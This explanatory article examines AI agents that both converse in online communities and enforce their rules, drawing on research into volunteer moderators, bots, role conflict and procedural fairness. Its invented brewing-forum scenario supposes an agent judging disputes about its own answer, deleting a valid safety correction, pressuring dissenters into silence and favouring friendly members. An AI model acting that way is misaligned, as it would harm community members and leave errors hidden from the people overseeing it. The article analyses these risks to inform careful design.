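# AI agents that both take part in an online community and enforce its rules

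## Members, moderators and agents that are both

A dual-role agent is an AI agent that takes part in an online community's conversation and can also sanction the community's members. The same account might answer a newcomer's question, argue about the answer with another member and then delete that member's post. An online community is a group of people, or of people and bots, who talk repeatedly in a shared forum, chat or server with its own norms. Unpaid volunteers do much of the everyday enforcement on Reddit, Discord, Twitch and Wikipedia, which all depend on such communities. Most of these volunteers are also members, so people have combined the two roles for decades. Programs have begun to combine them only recently, and few researchers have studied the result.

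### How volunteers run communities

Every community has norms, the expectations about conduct that members hold each other to, written down or not. A rule is a written norm that moderators may enforce. A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes on a member for breaking a norm, from a public rebuke to removal of a post or a ban. Small groups can manage with few rules. Reddit users interviewed for *No Community Can Do Everything* (2022) said that members of small forums police each other through votes and direct rebukes, and that rules become more numerous and stricter as membership grows.

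Reddit has more than 100,000 active communities, called subreddits, according to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024). The founder of a subreddit governs it with volunteer moderators whom the founder appoints, according to *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025). *Are Proactive Interventions for Reddit Communities Feasible?* (2021) reports that sitting moderators typically choose new colleagues from within the community and that their bans apply only there. Administrators, who are Reddit employees, enforce sitewide policy and can shut down an entire subreddit. A banned user can use Modmail, the moderators' shared message system, to appeal to the same team that issued the ban. *AppealMod* (2023) reproduces one exchange in which the moderators relented after some back and forth.

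Much of a moderator's work is more routine than banning people. A log of moderator actions in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) contains 12,336 removals of comments and links, 8,912 approvals and only 902 bans. It also records thousands of housekeeping tasks, such as relabelling posts and editing the community's wiki.

Discord communities, called servers, are divided into channels by topic. A server's owners assign "roles", sets of permissions that determine who may delete messages or mute and ban people. *A Party That Never Stops* (2025) describes the resulting hierarchy as local and visible, so members can see who holds authority. According to *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools* (2025), Discord moderators' duties may include joining conversations and supporting members who have problems, so taking part is sometimes part of a moderator's job. On Twitch,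 a live video site, viewers chat beside a broadcast while the streamer's chosen moderators watch the chat. Advertising one streamer's channel in another's chat is poor etiquette and may lead to a ban.

Wikipedia comes closest to holding elections. According to its page on administrators, a candidate for the role faces a seven-day public discussion in which any editor may comment and established editors vote. Most candidates with more than 75% support succeed. They can then block accounts, delete pages and lock pages against editing, and they continue to edit as volunteers.

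Most volunteer-run communities have no comparable procedure. In *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, Smith and Hill (2026) asked what keeps moderators accountable when members cannot vote them out. They followed 316 subreddits that had seen a publicised conflict over moderation. The rules or the moderating team were more likely to change in periods when members complained more about the moderators, but departures of active members had little or no such association. The finding is only a correlation, and it relies on an automatic classifier that identified complaints with about 72% accuracy. Still, it suggests that public complaints hold moderators accountable to some extent, as elections do elsewhere. That check could weaken if the moderator is a program, because a complaint may change nothing lasting until it reaches the operator, the person or company that configures and runs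 the agent.

### What scripted bots and language-model agents add

A scripted bot posts or enforces rules using fixed commands and patterns, without a language model. Moderators give Reddit's AutoModerator, for example, words or patterns to look for, and it acts on whatever matches.

In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 subreddits and found that bots had made 44.1% of them. About one action in seven was part of a dispute, in which at least two moderators, human or automated, made contradictory decisions about the same item. In 87% of the disputes a bot acted first and a human acted last, and the usual pattern was a bot's removal followed directly by a human's approval. In one example, a word filter removed a comment, a human moderator restored it and another human moderator removed it again.

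These figures do not measure the bots' error rate, because a mistaken removal that nobody rechecked counts as undisputed. The subreddits had volunteered to publish their logs, and many were political or controversial. The logs end in November 2022, before language models became widely available.

Bots also post messages in online communities. In *Discord Unveiled*, Aquino, Bento and colleagues (2025) collected 2.05 billion messages from 3,167 public Discord servers, of which bots had sent about 364 million. The most prolific bot was for virtual-reality poker. Others ran collecting games, while MEE6 and Dyno, two widely used moderation bots, helped to enforce rules and assign roles. A single scripted bot can offer both chat games and moderation, as popular bots on Twitch do.

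A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to read, write and take actions through tools. It can converse without a script and assess a post by its meaning. Reddit's Rules Hub, for example, compares posts with the "intent" of a rule, according to Android Authority (2026). A word filter that looks for an insult will also catch a member who quotes the insult to complain about it, but a language model may be able to distinguish the complaint from an attack.

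Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, expected language models to help communities by facilitating sensitive dialogues and by moderating toxic speech, which they discussed as separate applications. The same model can do both, and the only difference between an agent that talks and one that enforces rules may be a permission in the operator's settings.

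Communities also decide whether to let an agent participate at all. In March 2026 an agent named TomWikiAssist wrote and edited Wikipedia articles and replied to questions on its talk page, where it acknowledged that it had not applied for approval as a bot. A volunteer administrator then blocked it (IBTimes UK, *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*). TomWikiAssist had no power over other editors, so the objection was to its participation. The same month, Wikipedia's editors barred text generated by language models from new and existing articles, except for suggested refinements to an editor's own writing (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

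### Two scales

These programs can be compared on two scales, one for how much they take part in conversation and one for how much they enforce the rules. A program may stay out of the conversation, post scripted messages, or converse freely. In enforcement, it may have no role, advise (by reminding a member of a norm or suggesting a course of action to a moderator), flag posts for human review, or remove posts and ban accounts itself.

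| Program | Takes part | Enforces | Typical act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | Not at all | Flags or removes | Deletes any post that contains a listed word |
| Question-answering bot | Scripted messages or free conversation | Not at all | Replies to a newcomer's question |
| Discussion facilitator | Scripted messages or free conversation | Advises | Invites quiet members to speak and reminds the group of the time |
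| Dual-role agent | Free conversation | Removes or bans | Argues in a thread and can delete replies in it |

The facilitator is the type of agent most similar to the dual-role agent. *Designing AI-Infused Interactive Systems for Online Communities* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes several facilitators, including DebateBot, which sets time limits and tries to even out how much people contribute. Another agent in the review detects abusive or non-inclusive wording in a group chat, alerts the writer and suggests a different phrasing. This is advice, but if the agent rebuked the writer by name in front of the group, it would be imposing a mild sanction and would therefore have a dual role, even if it deleted nothing.

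The idea of an agent with both roles predates the technology that makes it practical. *Beyond Dyadic Interactions* (Seering, Luria and colleagues, 2019) describes a bot that would start as a regular user, open about being a bot, and try to earn enough trust that members would gradually promote it to a position of authority, roughly as human moderators are chosen. The bot was one of hundreds of concepts from a design exercise, and the researchers did not build it. They also reviewed 104 papers on chatbots. In 91 of them the bot talked mainly with one person at a time, and in none had the designers intended it to be a member of a community.

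The later review by Zhang and colleagues covers 77 AI systems for online communities and sorts their functions into support for contributing, reading, group interaction and moderation. Most of the moderation functions leave the final decision to a human. Live cases have appeared since, including an administrator agent on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, but there is still little direct evidence on dual-role agents. Studies of human moderators cover both roles, but not in software. Studies of scripted bots and of language models as judges mostly cover enforcement by systems with no stake in the conversation, and it is an open question how far their findings apply to an agent that has just been arguing with the person it is about to sanction.

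### A dispute about bottle pressure

In an invented example, a member of a home-brewing forum asks how much sugar they can safely add to beer before sealing the bottles. Yeast turns the sugar into carbon dioxide, which makes the beer fizzy, but too much sugar can burst the glass. The forum's agent answers with a figure. A second member replies that the figure is wrong, that somebody will end up with glass in their hand, and that only an idiot would trust this stupid machine. A third member reports the reply as abusive and asks the moderator on duty, which is the same agent, to remove it.

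The agent, or the operator who wrote its instructions, now has several decisions to make:

- Should the agent handle the report at all? It could practise recusal, which means stepping aside from a decision in which one has a personal part, and pass the report to a human moderator or to a separate program.
- Does the reply break a rule? The forum may forbid insults to members without having settled whether the agent counts as one. The jibe about "an idiot" could also cover the person who asked the question.
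- Was the agent's figure right? If it was too high, deleting the reply would delete a safety warning.
- What should happen to a post that is rude and possibly correct? The agent could leave it up, ask the author to reword it, or remove it and restate the objection politely.
- Does the author deserve a warning or a ban as well, and would the agent choose the same sanction if the insult had been aimed at somebody else?
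- Should the agent defend its figure in the thread while the report is open? A rebuttal and a removal notice from one account would be hard for readers to tell apart.
- Who hears the appeal?

Wikipedia has a policy on this problem among human editors, who should generally not act as administrators in disputes they have been involved in, because they may be, or may appear to be, unable to judge objectively. Earlier contact in a purely administrative role, such as giving a calm warning, does not make an administrator involved. Involved administrators may still act in straightforward cases, such as blatant vandalism, where any reasonable administrator would probably have done the same. The brewing agent is involved by that standard because it took a position on the point in dispute, and a reply that may contain a valid correction is not a straightforward case.

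A member whose post is removed may accept the decision only because they fear a ban, or they may see the enforcer as legitimate, meaning they believe it has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed. An operator can give an agent the power to delete posts but cannot make members see it as legitimate. Seering and colleagues point out that a chatbot's legitimacy in a community depends on the members, and that standards differ even between very similar communities.

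Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how a decision was made, as distinct from its outcome. The author might accept the post's removal if a human had checked the sugar figure first, but resent it if nobody had.

Role conflict occurs when meeting the expectations of one role makes it harder to meet those of another. Members who ask the agent a question expect it to stand by a sound answer and correct a bad one, but those who report a post to it expect a moderator with no interest in whose answer stays up.

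## Why the two roles can conflict, and why they can help each other

Sociologists and psychologists study role conflict as part of role theory. The encyclopedia entry *Role Theory* traces the theory to a comparison of social life with the stage. People in a recognised position, such as teacher or referee, behave in characteristic ways, partly because they and others expect it.

Many early role theorists assumed that a stable group agrees on what each position requires. Neal Gross, Robert Kahn and their colleagues argued instead that powerful people in organisations often hold opposing norms for how the same person should behave, which causes problems for the person and the organisation. In *Organizational Stress* (1964), Kahn's team described several kinds of role conflict, including when two superiors want incompatible things from one employee and when one employee holds two positions with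 incompatible duties. The team also studied role ambiguity, in which a position's requirements are unclear.

A dual-role agent can face all of these. Its operator may want lively threads while the community's members want orderly ones, and nobody may have told the agent which comes first. According to Newton and Keenan's *Role stress reexamined*, Kahn's team looked for causes in the person, in relations between people and in the organisation. Newton and Keenan applied this scheme to young engineers. For an agent, the organisation probably matters most, because the operator writes its instructions and grants its powers.

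Members of a community can expect incompatible things of an agent even if the agent does not feel torn. Much of role theory presumes a participant who is aware of other people's expectations, but structural role theorists look only at stable patterns in how people in different positions treat one another. Seering, Flores and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Roles of Bots*, took this structural approach to bots on Twitch and pointed out that researchers had mainly reserved formal role analysis for humans.

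Role theory is better at identifying where conflict will arise than at predicting how much there will be. Theorists disagree even about whether "role" means a position, the behaviour that goes with it or the expectations about that behaviour. People with conflicting roles also do not always try to escape them.

### Judging one's own cause

For one kind of conflict, lawyers have a firmer rule that nobody should judge their own cause. James Madison explained in the tenth *Federalist* essay (1787) that a judge's interest would bias the judgment. The English case *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852) shows that the appearance of bias matters too. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, had ruled in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. The House of Lords set the ruling aside, although Lord Campbell said nobody could suppose that the shares had influenced Cottenham.

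Judges allow an exception where nobody else has the power to decide, which may be the case on a forum with a single volunteer moderator. The exception usually doesn't apply to an agent that can pass reports to a human, although an urgent report may arrive while the human is asleep.

The principle also needs a limit. An author is clearly a party to a dispute about their own post, and someone who has argued the same point in the thread is nearly one. But if any earlier conversation with a member disqualified a moderator, no active member could moderate. Wikipedia's rule on involved administrators is one attempt to set this limit.

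### Why people accept decisions they dislike

The own-cause rule protects the quality of a decision and public trust in it. Psychologists have studied that trust separately. Tyler (2006), in *Why People Obey the Law*, argues that people obey mainly because they see the law as legitimate, and much less because they fear punishment. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, add that regulating people through threats can undermine their own commitment to the rules. If the same holds online, members of a forum that relies on bans may mostly learn to avoid getting caught.

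Authorities earn legitimacy largely by following fair procedures. Tyler (2007), in *Does the American Public Accept the Rule of Law?*, describes what people look for:

- **Voice:** they want a chance to state their case before the decision.
- **Neutrality:** they want the authority to apply rules consistently to the facts and to leave its personal opinions out.
- **Respect:** they want politeness and regard for their rights.
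- **Trust:** they want to believe that the authority means well, which they judge partly by whether it listens and explains itself.

Tyler reports that people's judgments about the procedure affect whether they accept a decision more than the outcome does, and that these judgments matter to the losers as well. The evidence includes a study in which Tyler and Yuen Huo compared the effects of procedure and outcome, using interviews with 1,656 people in Oakland and Los Angeles who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, as well as other research. In an experiment in Canberra, drunk drivers who experienced a fairer procedure were more likely to obey the law several years later.

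There are three reasons to be careful in applying these findings to a forum. Much of the evidence is self-reported, and people who lost may call the procedure unfair because they lost. Forum members can also leave more easily than people dealing with the police. Most importantly, Tyler finds that people want third parties, such as judges, to settle conflicts as long as they act fairly, but an agent that has been arguing in the thread is no longer a third party.

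*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword". People may accept a wrong decision because the procedure was patient and courteous, and language models can very easily be both. Acceptance alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent moderates well.

Sara Kiesler, Robert Kraut and colleagues turned similar ideas into advice for people who run online communities. In the propositions listed in the notes *OC Kraut Design Claims*, they recommend consistent criteria, a chance to argue one's case, a route of appeal, and sanctions that start mild and become more severe. They also propose that moderation seems more legitimate when the people who decide are impartial community members with limited or rotating power.

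Under that proposition, membership and impartiality are compatible, and for most decisions they are. A moderator who regularly talks about brewing can still fairly judge a quarrel between two strangers about hops. Membership and impartiality conflict when the moderator is a party to the quarrel or a friend of someone who is. An agent that permanently holds the power to ban also fails the condition about limited or rotating power, however fairly it behaves.

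### How taking part can damage enforcement

A moderator who judges disputes about their own posts may want to win. Even a moderator acting in good faith will tend to find objections to their own answers weak, because they believe what they posted. *The Virtues of Moderation* (Grimmelmann, 2015), a legal study of how online communities govern themselves, describes a related abuse called manipulation. A moderator on a science site might delete posts by climate scientists and leave up posts by climate change deniers. Each deletion could cite a genuine rule, so the bias would show only in the pattern of deletions.

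Moderators who take part in a community also make friends there. In *The Virtues of Moderation* (2015), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter about Grimmelmann's article of the same name, one member described fair moderation that "gets slowly corrupted" as a persistent clique lobbies the moderators. Some leniency towards regulars is reasonable, since a moderator who knows somebody's sense of humour can better judge what a remark meant. It becomes favouritism when a friend and a stranger do the same thing in the same circumstances and the moderator penalises only the stranger.

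Members may speak less freely when an enforcer is present, even if it never acts. A member who is unsure what will count against them can stay safe by saying nothing, but then there is no decision for them to contest. This effect is hard to study because unposted messages leave no record. It is welcome when it deters abuse and harmful when it deters legitimate disagreement.

When a moderator argues with members, opponents who fear a ban may concede or leave the discussion, even if nobody has threatened them, and the moderator may mistake their silence for agreement. Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues propose that people comply more with requests from those with high status. That is useful when a moderator asks for help with the wiki, but it distorts a debate about whether the wiki is correct.

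Members may also be unable to tell whether a moderator's remark is an opinion or a warning. Grimmelmann gives the example of "NO SPOILERS!", which is both a contribution to the conversation and a gentle act of moderation. From an ordinary member it is a request, but from someone who can ban people it might be the last warning. Some members will treat a casual opinion as an order, and others will ignore a real warning and then complain, with some justification, that nobody warned them.

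### The case for a moderator who takes part

Keeping the roles apart also has drawbacks. Norms emerge from the way members treat one another, and Grimmelmann argues that moderators cannot create them by decree. Written rules record only some of these norms. A participant learns that "you absolute muppet" is affectionate in one thread and hostile in another, but an outsider may never discover this. Companies save money by sending posts to outsourced reviewers, but Grimmelmann observes that this assembly-line work makes human moderation almost as inflexible as software.

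A participant also has a motive to moderate well, because they have to live with the results. Grimmelmann argues that differences in motive matter mainly when a community separates the roles clearly, for example by hiring professional moderators, or when its members have incompatible goals. On this view, a stake in the community is a qualification for moderating it. A moderator can care whether the forum survives and still be impartial between two members.

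Setting an example can reduce the need for sanctions. In MetaFilter's early days, its founder, Matthew Haughey, wrote most of the posts and joined every discussion to show members how to behave. Punishment is a less reliable way to teach norms. Grimmelmann cites research on comment sections in which people wrote worse posts after other users had downvoted them. In their design study of chatbots as community members, Seering and colleagues note that moderators on most sites teach newcomers the norms only after newcomers break them. They suggest that a chatbot could model good behaviour earlier.

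Members can question a moderator who takes part in the community, but if an unseen reviewer removes a post, its author has nobody to ask. MetaFilter's moderators left a short reason on each deleted post, and they or concerned members took contested decisions to a separate discussion area. Members who know a moderator from ordinary conversation may find it easier to ask for a reason and judge whether the reply is sincere.

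Finally, enforcers earn standing by taking part in the community. One MetaFilter user said the moderators were credible because they had repeatedly proved they understood how communities work and had handled most issues patiently. Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues expect people to comply more with requests from those they like. An enforcer that never takes part lacks that goodwill when it makes an unpopular decision.

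The benefits of participation build up over months, whereas the bias of judging one's own case arises in particular disputes. This makes recusal attractive, because a moderator can take part freely and step aside when personally involved. But recusal does little for members who are nervous about disagreeing with a moderator or unsure how to take its remarks, since the moderator's power affects them before there is a case to decide. The moderators who participate most would also have to step aside most often.

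### What changes when the enforcer is an AI agent

Human moderators have friends in the group and a reputation to protect. AcaWiki's *Understanding and Responding to Online Harassment* summarises experiments in which social image motivated Wikipedia's administrators more than reciprocity or altruism. An agent has no comparable reputation to defend, so the wish to win an argument should influence it less. Loyalty to friends should also have less influence, although models have measurable biases of their own. An agent can still make honest mistakes, and a model that has given a wrong answer may well find that answer convincing when it judges an objection to it.

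An agent's lack of a stake in the community also weakens the case for having it participate. A volunteer moderator who drives away good contributors is left with a duller forum, but an agent doesn't suffer that loss. Members may therefore give less weight to its standing.

Members know that human moderators sleep and miss things. An agent can read every thread and reply to every objection without tiring, which should make members more guarded and put more pressure on anyone who argues with it. There are also more remarks that members might take as warnings. Favouritism could weaken, however, because the agent deals with everyone, not just a circle of regulars.

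An agent that is always present in a community can learn a great deal about it without posting. It can read years of archives, whereas a human volunteer learns much of this by taking part. Local knowledge is therefore a weaker reason for giving both roles to an agent than to a person. In 2015, Grimmelmann considered software weakest at norm-setting because it did not understand human subtleties. Language models have narrowed that gap, so the objection now has less force.

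An agent that posts everywhere sets a visible example, good or bad, and it may also drown out the members whose norms it is supposed to follow. Seering and colleagues found that in 2018 the average Twitch bot sent well over ten times as many messages as the average human. If an agent posts at that rate, much of what it learns about local norms will come from its own posts and the replies to them.

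An operator can give a dispute to a second copy of the agent and hide the names, including the agent's own, whereas a human moderator can't choose to forget having written a post. Hiding names should reduce favouritism and any bias that depends on recognising the author. But the second copy is likely to share the first one's mistaken beliefs, so this is a much weaker form of recusal than handing the case to another person.

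Several copies in one thread could also look like a majority when they are repeating one opinion, which would put more pressure on a dissenter. Questions become harder to answer well, because the copy that explains a removal may not be the one that decided on it. Standing becomes fragile too, because members who trust one copy may trust them all, and one bad ban can then discredit every copy. Grimmelmann warns that software, unlike a team of people, can fail all at once.

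The company that runs an agent may have a stake even if the agent has none. If a sugar manufacturer ran the brewing forum, its agent would be judging complaints about the manufacturer's own product, and the problem of judging one's own cause would return in full. Favouritism could return too if the operator told the agent to be lenient with paying customers. Members may also keep quiet because they do not know who reads the agent's logs.

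An operator can change an agent more easily than a community can change a person. The operator can make the agent label every official warning as official, or stop it from banning anyone it has argued with. Whether members can challenge the agent's decisions also depends on the operator. An agent can explain a decision at length and even concede that it was wrong, but in Grimmelmann's account the owner of the infrastructure has control that members cannot appeal against.

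### The bottle dispute again

In the brewing example, suppose the agent confused gallons with litres when it calculated how much sugar to add. Even with no pride to protect, it may repeat the mistake if it checks the figure the same way, conclude that the critic is wrong, and see only the insult. A second copy that does not know who wrote the answer might judge the insult more fairly but still miss the mistake. A human who looks up the right amount would be a better check than either copy.

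The third member, who reported the reply, may be a regular who thanks the agent every week, while the critic may complain about the agent just as often. Those histories are relevant to whether "idiot" was banter, but not to how much sugar a bottle can safely hold.

Now suppose the agent writes, "I stand by that figure. Please keep this civil." The first sentence is an opinion and the second may be a warning, but a nervous reader could take both as an order to drop the subject. Another member who has spotted the mix-up might then say nothing. The person who asked the question would bottle the beer with too much sugar, and there would be no sign of the error in the moderation log.

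Taking part could also help the agent resolve the situation. An agent familiar with the forum might know that its members treat any talk of burst bottles as a safety matter and forgive rudeness on the subject. Because it wrote the original answer, it can correct the figure where the questioner will see it, thank the critic and ask them to leave out the insult next time. Newcomers would then see how the forum handles a correction. The critic could ask how the mistake happened, and a good reply might earn the agent some trust. All of this depends on the agent recognising its own error, which is where its judgment is least reliable.

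### What evidence would tell

Counting removals cannot settle these questions, because an agent that argues will attract more rude replies than one that stays quiet. Useful comparisons keep the posts the same and vary the agent's part in the thread or its power to punish.

| Mechanism | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging disputes about its own posts | The agent removes rude replies to itself more often than equally rude replies to others | Removal rates match once independent readers have rated the replies as equally rude |
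| Favouring friendly members | Members who often agree with the agent get milder sanctions for the same offence | Sanctions stay the same when researchers swap the names on identical posts |
| Members speaking less freely | Polite disagreement falls when members learn that the agent can ban them | Abuse falls but polite disagreement does not |
| Argument backed by power | Members concede in public but keep their view in a private survey, more so when the agent can ban them | Public concessions match private views whether or not the agent can ban |
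| Opinion or warning | Members disagree about which of the agent's remarks were official warnings | Members identify its warnings as reliably as those from an account that only issues notices |
| Knowing the local norms | Members dispute fewer decisions by an agent that takes part than by one that only reads | The agent that only reads does equally well |
| Setting an example | Newcomers who talk with the agent break fewer rules than those who only receive the written rules | Both groups break rules equally often |
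| Being open to question | Members who can question the agent accept more of the removals that it upholds | Acceptance rises only when the agent reverses its decision |
| Earned standing | Members accept a sanction more readily from an agent with a long helpful record than from a new one | The agent's record makes no difference once it gives the same reason |

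## What is known from human moderators who are also members

Studies of moderators who are also members have mostly been retrospective. Researchers can rarely change only the moderator's part in the conversation while keeping the post the same, so their findings show correlations more clearly than causes.

### Active members as new moderators

Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, measured how Reddit users talk about their own moderators. They searched public posts and comments from January 2020 to June 2021 for the words "mod" and "moderator", leaving out anything that sitting moderators had written. They used one language model to remove irrelevant uses, such as "mods" to cars and video games, and a second to sort the rest by attitude to the moderators. Of the remaining 1.89 million posts and comments,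 which came from 8,477 communities, about 40% were negative and 9% positive.

The second model labelled 72.4% of a test sample correctly. Human labellers got 89.0% right, so the task is hard even for people. With so many comments, random mistakes matter little because they mostly make the communities look more alike, but a systematic mistake, such as reading sarcasm as praise, would not average out.

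The researchers used archived copies of subreddits' moderator lists to work out when each moderator was appointed. They measured how the talk changed from the four weeks before an appointment to the four weeks after it, then compared those changes between different kinds of appointee. Suppose the share of positive talk rises from 10% to 12% after one community appoints an active member, and from 10% to 11% after another appoints an inactive one. The estimated benefit of choosing the active member is one point rather than two, because something else may have raised the share in both communities.

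One study of Reddit looked at whether new moderators had posted in the community before their appointment, posted there while serving, and posted elsewhere on Reddit beforehand. The positive share of talk about moderators rose by 2.5 percentage points after communities appointed moderators who did all three, and fell by 0.5 points after they appointed moderators who did none. Posting in the community while serving had the strongest association with positive talk. Negative talk tended to fall after any appointment, perhaps because an extra moderator leaves less work for the others.

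This supports the case for moderators who take part but doesn't prove it. Nobody assigned moderators to communities at random, and a community that attracts engaged volunteers may already be improving. Causation could also run the other way, since a warm welcome may lead a new moderator to post more. And a popular member's appointment may bring a burst of congratulations that lasts about as long as the study's four-week window.

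Weld and colleagues suggest that active members may moderate better because they know the community, or that people may value a moderator they can see and hold to account. Their data cannot separate these explanations or show whether active moderators were fairer. They tried to identify complaints about bias, but their classifier was not accurate enough. A moderator who was likeable and lenient with friends could have raised the positive share. The study also measured how much moderators posted but not what they wrote, so moderators who welcomed newcomers and those who picked fights would both count as active.

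In the same data, stricter moderation usually goes with more complaints about moderators. Outside news communities, 26% of talk about moderators was negative where they removed up to 1% of content, and 33% where they removed 2% to 3%. News communities showed the opposite pattern, with 48% negative at the lower level of removal and 39% at the higher one. People who come for news may be more grateful when moderators remove junk. Unruly communities may produce both more removals and more complaints, so a moderator cannot use these figures to decide how strict to be.

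### Setting an example

Moderators who take part can also influence how other members behave. In *Shaping Pro and Anti-Social Behavior on Twitch Through Moderation and Example-Setting*, Seering, Kraut and Dabbish (2017) collected about 21 million chat messages from several hundred Twitch channels in March 2016. They tracked three things that a program could easily recognise: spam (messages full of capital letters, symbols or emotes, which are Twitch's small pictures), questions, and smiley faces. They checked whether each became more common in the ten messages after somebody posted an example, allowing for how common it had been in the ten messages before.

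Smileys, questions and spam all became more common after someone posted an example, and the increase was larger when that person was a moderator. The share of messages with smileys rose by 333% after a moderator's smiley and by 233% after a regular user's. For questions, the increases were 76% after a moderator's example and 52% after a regular user's, and for spam they were 68% and 39%. Smileys were rare to begin with, so the 333% rise was from about one message in a hundred to about four.

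The spam figures suggest that members copy a moderator's bad habits too. Status also seems to encourage copying only if it comes from the community itself. Users with Twitch Turbo, a paid account whose badge appears across the whole site, inspired less copying of spam and smileys than users with no badge.

The effects faded quickly. The correlation between the amounts of spam in neighbouring blocks of ten messages was 0.29, and it fell to 0.15 when fifty messages separated the blocks. Seering and colleagues concluded that a few messages are unlikely to change a channel's culture, although repeated examples might. They also had no record of the video. If the streamer told a joke, everybody might smile in response, and the moderators might react first only because they were paying the most attention.

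Bans also deterred spam. Spam rose by 47% after a spam message that went unpunished, but by only 13% after one that got its author banned. Most bans came within a second of the message, so bots probably issued them. Deterrence, at least, does not seem to require a human moderator.

### Ties, duties and strain

For *Volunteer Moderators in Twitch Micro Communities*, Wohn (2019) interviewed 20 people who moderated channels where the chat moved slowly enough to read. Streamers had approached 18 of them about moderating, usually after noticing that they were friendly and watched often. Asking to become a moderator was close to taboo. One moderator felt she had been doing the job before she had the title, because she was already keeping the conversation going.

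The moderators disagreed about how much to talk. One made a point of welcoming newcomers and chatted more when the channel went quiet, so that the streamer would not seem to have no audience. Another usually stayed out of conversations that were going well. Viewers had complained about "too many swords in chat", referring to the badge Twitch puts beside moderators' names, and the second moderator worried that people would feel unable to talk while she was watching. Her concern supports the idea that members speak less freely when an enforcer is present, although it is her impression of what viewers felt.

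Moderators could not turn the badge off, even when they wanted to chat as ordinary viewers. Some found it awkward to enforce the rules against viewers they considered friends. Wohn did not measure whether they went easier on those friends.

Some moderators separated the roles in another way, by volunteering to be the "bad guy". They handled the bans and took the resulting anger so that the streamer could stay likeable. Others enjoyed the power, including one who said it was satisfying after a long day at work to get rid of "some idiot in chat" with a click.

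The work could also be distressing. Banned viewers sent abuse and occasionally death threats, and half the interviewees had encountered viewers who were depressed, angry or suicidal. One moderator still wondered whether he could have done more for a man who had refused help. Several felt that streamers took them for granted. The sample was small, English-speaking and mostly white and male, so the interviews show which difficulties arise but not how common they are.

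Reddit's moderators answer to more people than those who moderate for a single streamer. *The Civic Labor of Volunteer Moderators Online* (Matias, 2019) draws on more than a dozen interviews and material from a pool of over 52,000 subreddits. Earlier scholars had treated moderation separately as unpaid labour for a company, as civic participation, or as rule by a small group. An earlier version of the paper, *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* (2016), describes moderators managing all three relationships at once, with their community, their fellow moderators and the company. This can create role conflict. For example, a moderator who deletes an angry thread about Reddit might please the company, infuriate members and divide the team.

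Moderators' duties also vary. *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022) found that the share of their work that involved removing content differed greatly between subreddits, which challenges the assumption that removal is their main task. A moderator who rarely removes anything may still do a lot of other work, which a study that counts only removals would miss.

### Bias and entrenched leadership

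Members often suspect moderators of punishing opinions they dislike. Shen, Yoder and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, tested this suspicion on Big Issues Debate, a group on the knitting site Ravelry where conservatives were a minority and complained of unfair treatment. They analysed 350,376 posts from about ten years, using other members' "agree" and "disagree" tags to identify who held minority views. They also used a language-analysis program to account for dismissive or provocative wording, since a ruder group should expect more sanctions.

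The odds of moderators acting against members with minority views were more than five times as high as for other members, even when the posts contained similar amounts of risky wording. The researchers called the effect small (a standardised size of 0.13), and moderators acted on few posts from either group, but a member who posted every day might still have noticed the difference.

The forum barred moderators from debating in threads they moderated, and they rarely debated elsewhere on the forum. Their apparent bias therefore cannot have come from wanting to win an argument in the thread. Such a ban stops moderators from punishing people they are arguing with, but it does not remove their opinions.

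The bias may have started with the members, who flagged the posts that moderators acted on. The majority had more people to flag the minority's posts, so even impartial moderators would have seen more of the minority's offences and penalised it more often. Vague rules such as "Behave civilly" also left room for bias, since moderators could apply them selectively and members could convince themselves that they had been civil.

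Most sanctioned members accepted that they had broken a rule but complained that others had done the same without being punished. Researchers cannot detect that kind of unfairness by checking only the posts that moderators removed. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* examines 48 removed posts and comments from temporary accounts and concludes that moderators treated these accounts fairly because the removals were justified. But the removals would look just as justified if moderators had deleted every offence by a stranger and overlooked half of those by regulars.

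A study of more than a hundred subreddits found evidence of political bias on Reddit too. Moderators were more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics, and the bias was not confined to one side. Justin Huang, a marketing researcher at the University of Michigan, described the study in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (Godfrey, 2024).

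Personal standing may matter as well. Crowe (2025), in *:Chatting: Errors in Live Streamer Discord Servers*, writes that moderators are less likely to warn or mute long-standing members than newcomers for breaking a server's rule against discussing politics. Crowe bases this on experience moderating such servers, without systematic data. Some of the leniency could be reasonable, since regulars may know better how to raise a touchy subject without starting a fight.

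Moderators who favour their friends are harder to correct if they stay for years and choose their own colleagues. Weld and colleagues found that the moderators they could track served for more than four years on average. Long service brings experience, but it also gives a small group time to become entrenched. Open recruitment does not easily solve this, because both praise and complaints increased after communities appointed moderators they had advertised for.

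Moderators and members also disagree about how communities should be run. Bulat, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The psychology of volunteer moderators*, cite a survey in which most Reddit users wanted more democracy, while more than half of the moderators did not favour it. Their own survey of 605 moderators linked involving members in rule-making to a stronger sense of fairness among moderators but a weaker sense of belonging. The direction of both links is uncertain. Answers ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" on a seven-point scale, and the averages, about 2 for fairness and 3 for belonging, make most sense if low numbers meant agreement. Unless the researchers reversed the scale before their analysis, both links would run the other way.

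### Wikipedia's rule on involved administrators

Wikipedia has a rule against administrators acting in disputes in which they are involved, and editors interpret "involved" broadly. It covers past conflicts with the editor concerned and earlier disputes about the topic, however old. An administrator who argued with an editor last year over an article about a politician should therefore leave any block of that editor to another administrator, even if the new offence is on a different page.

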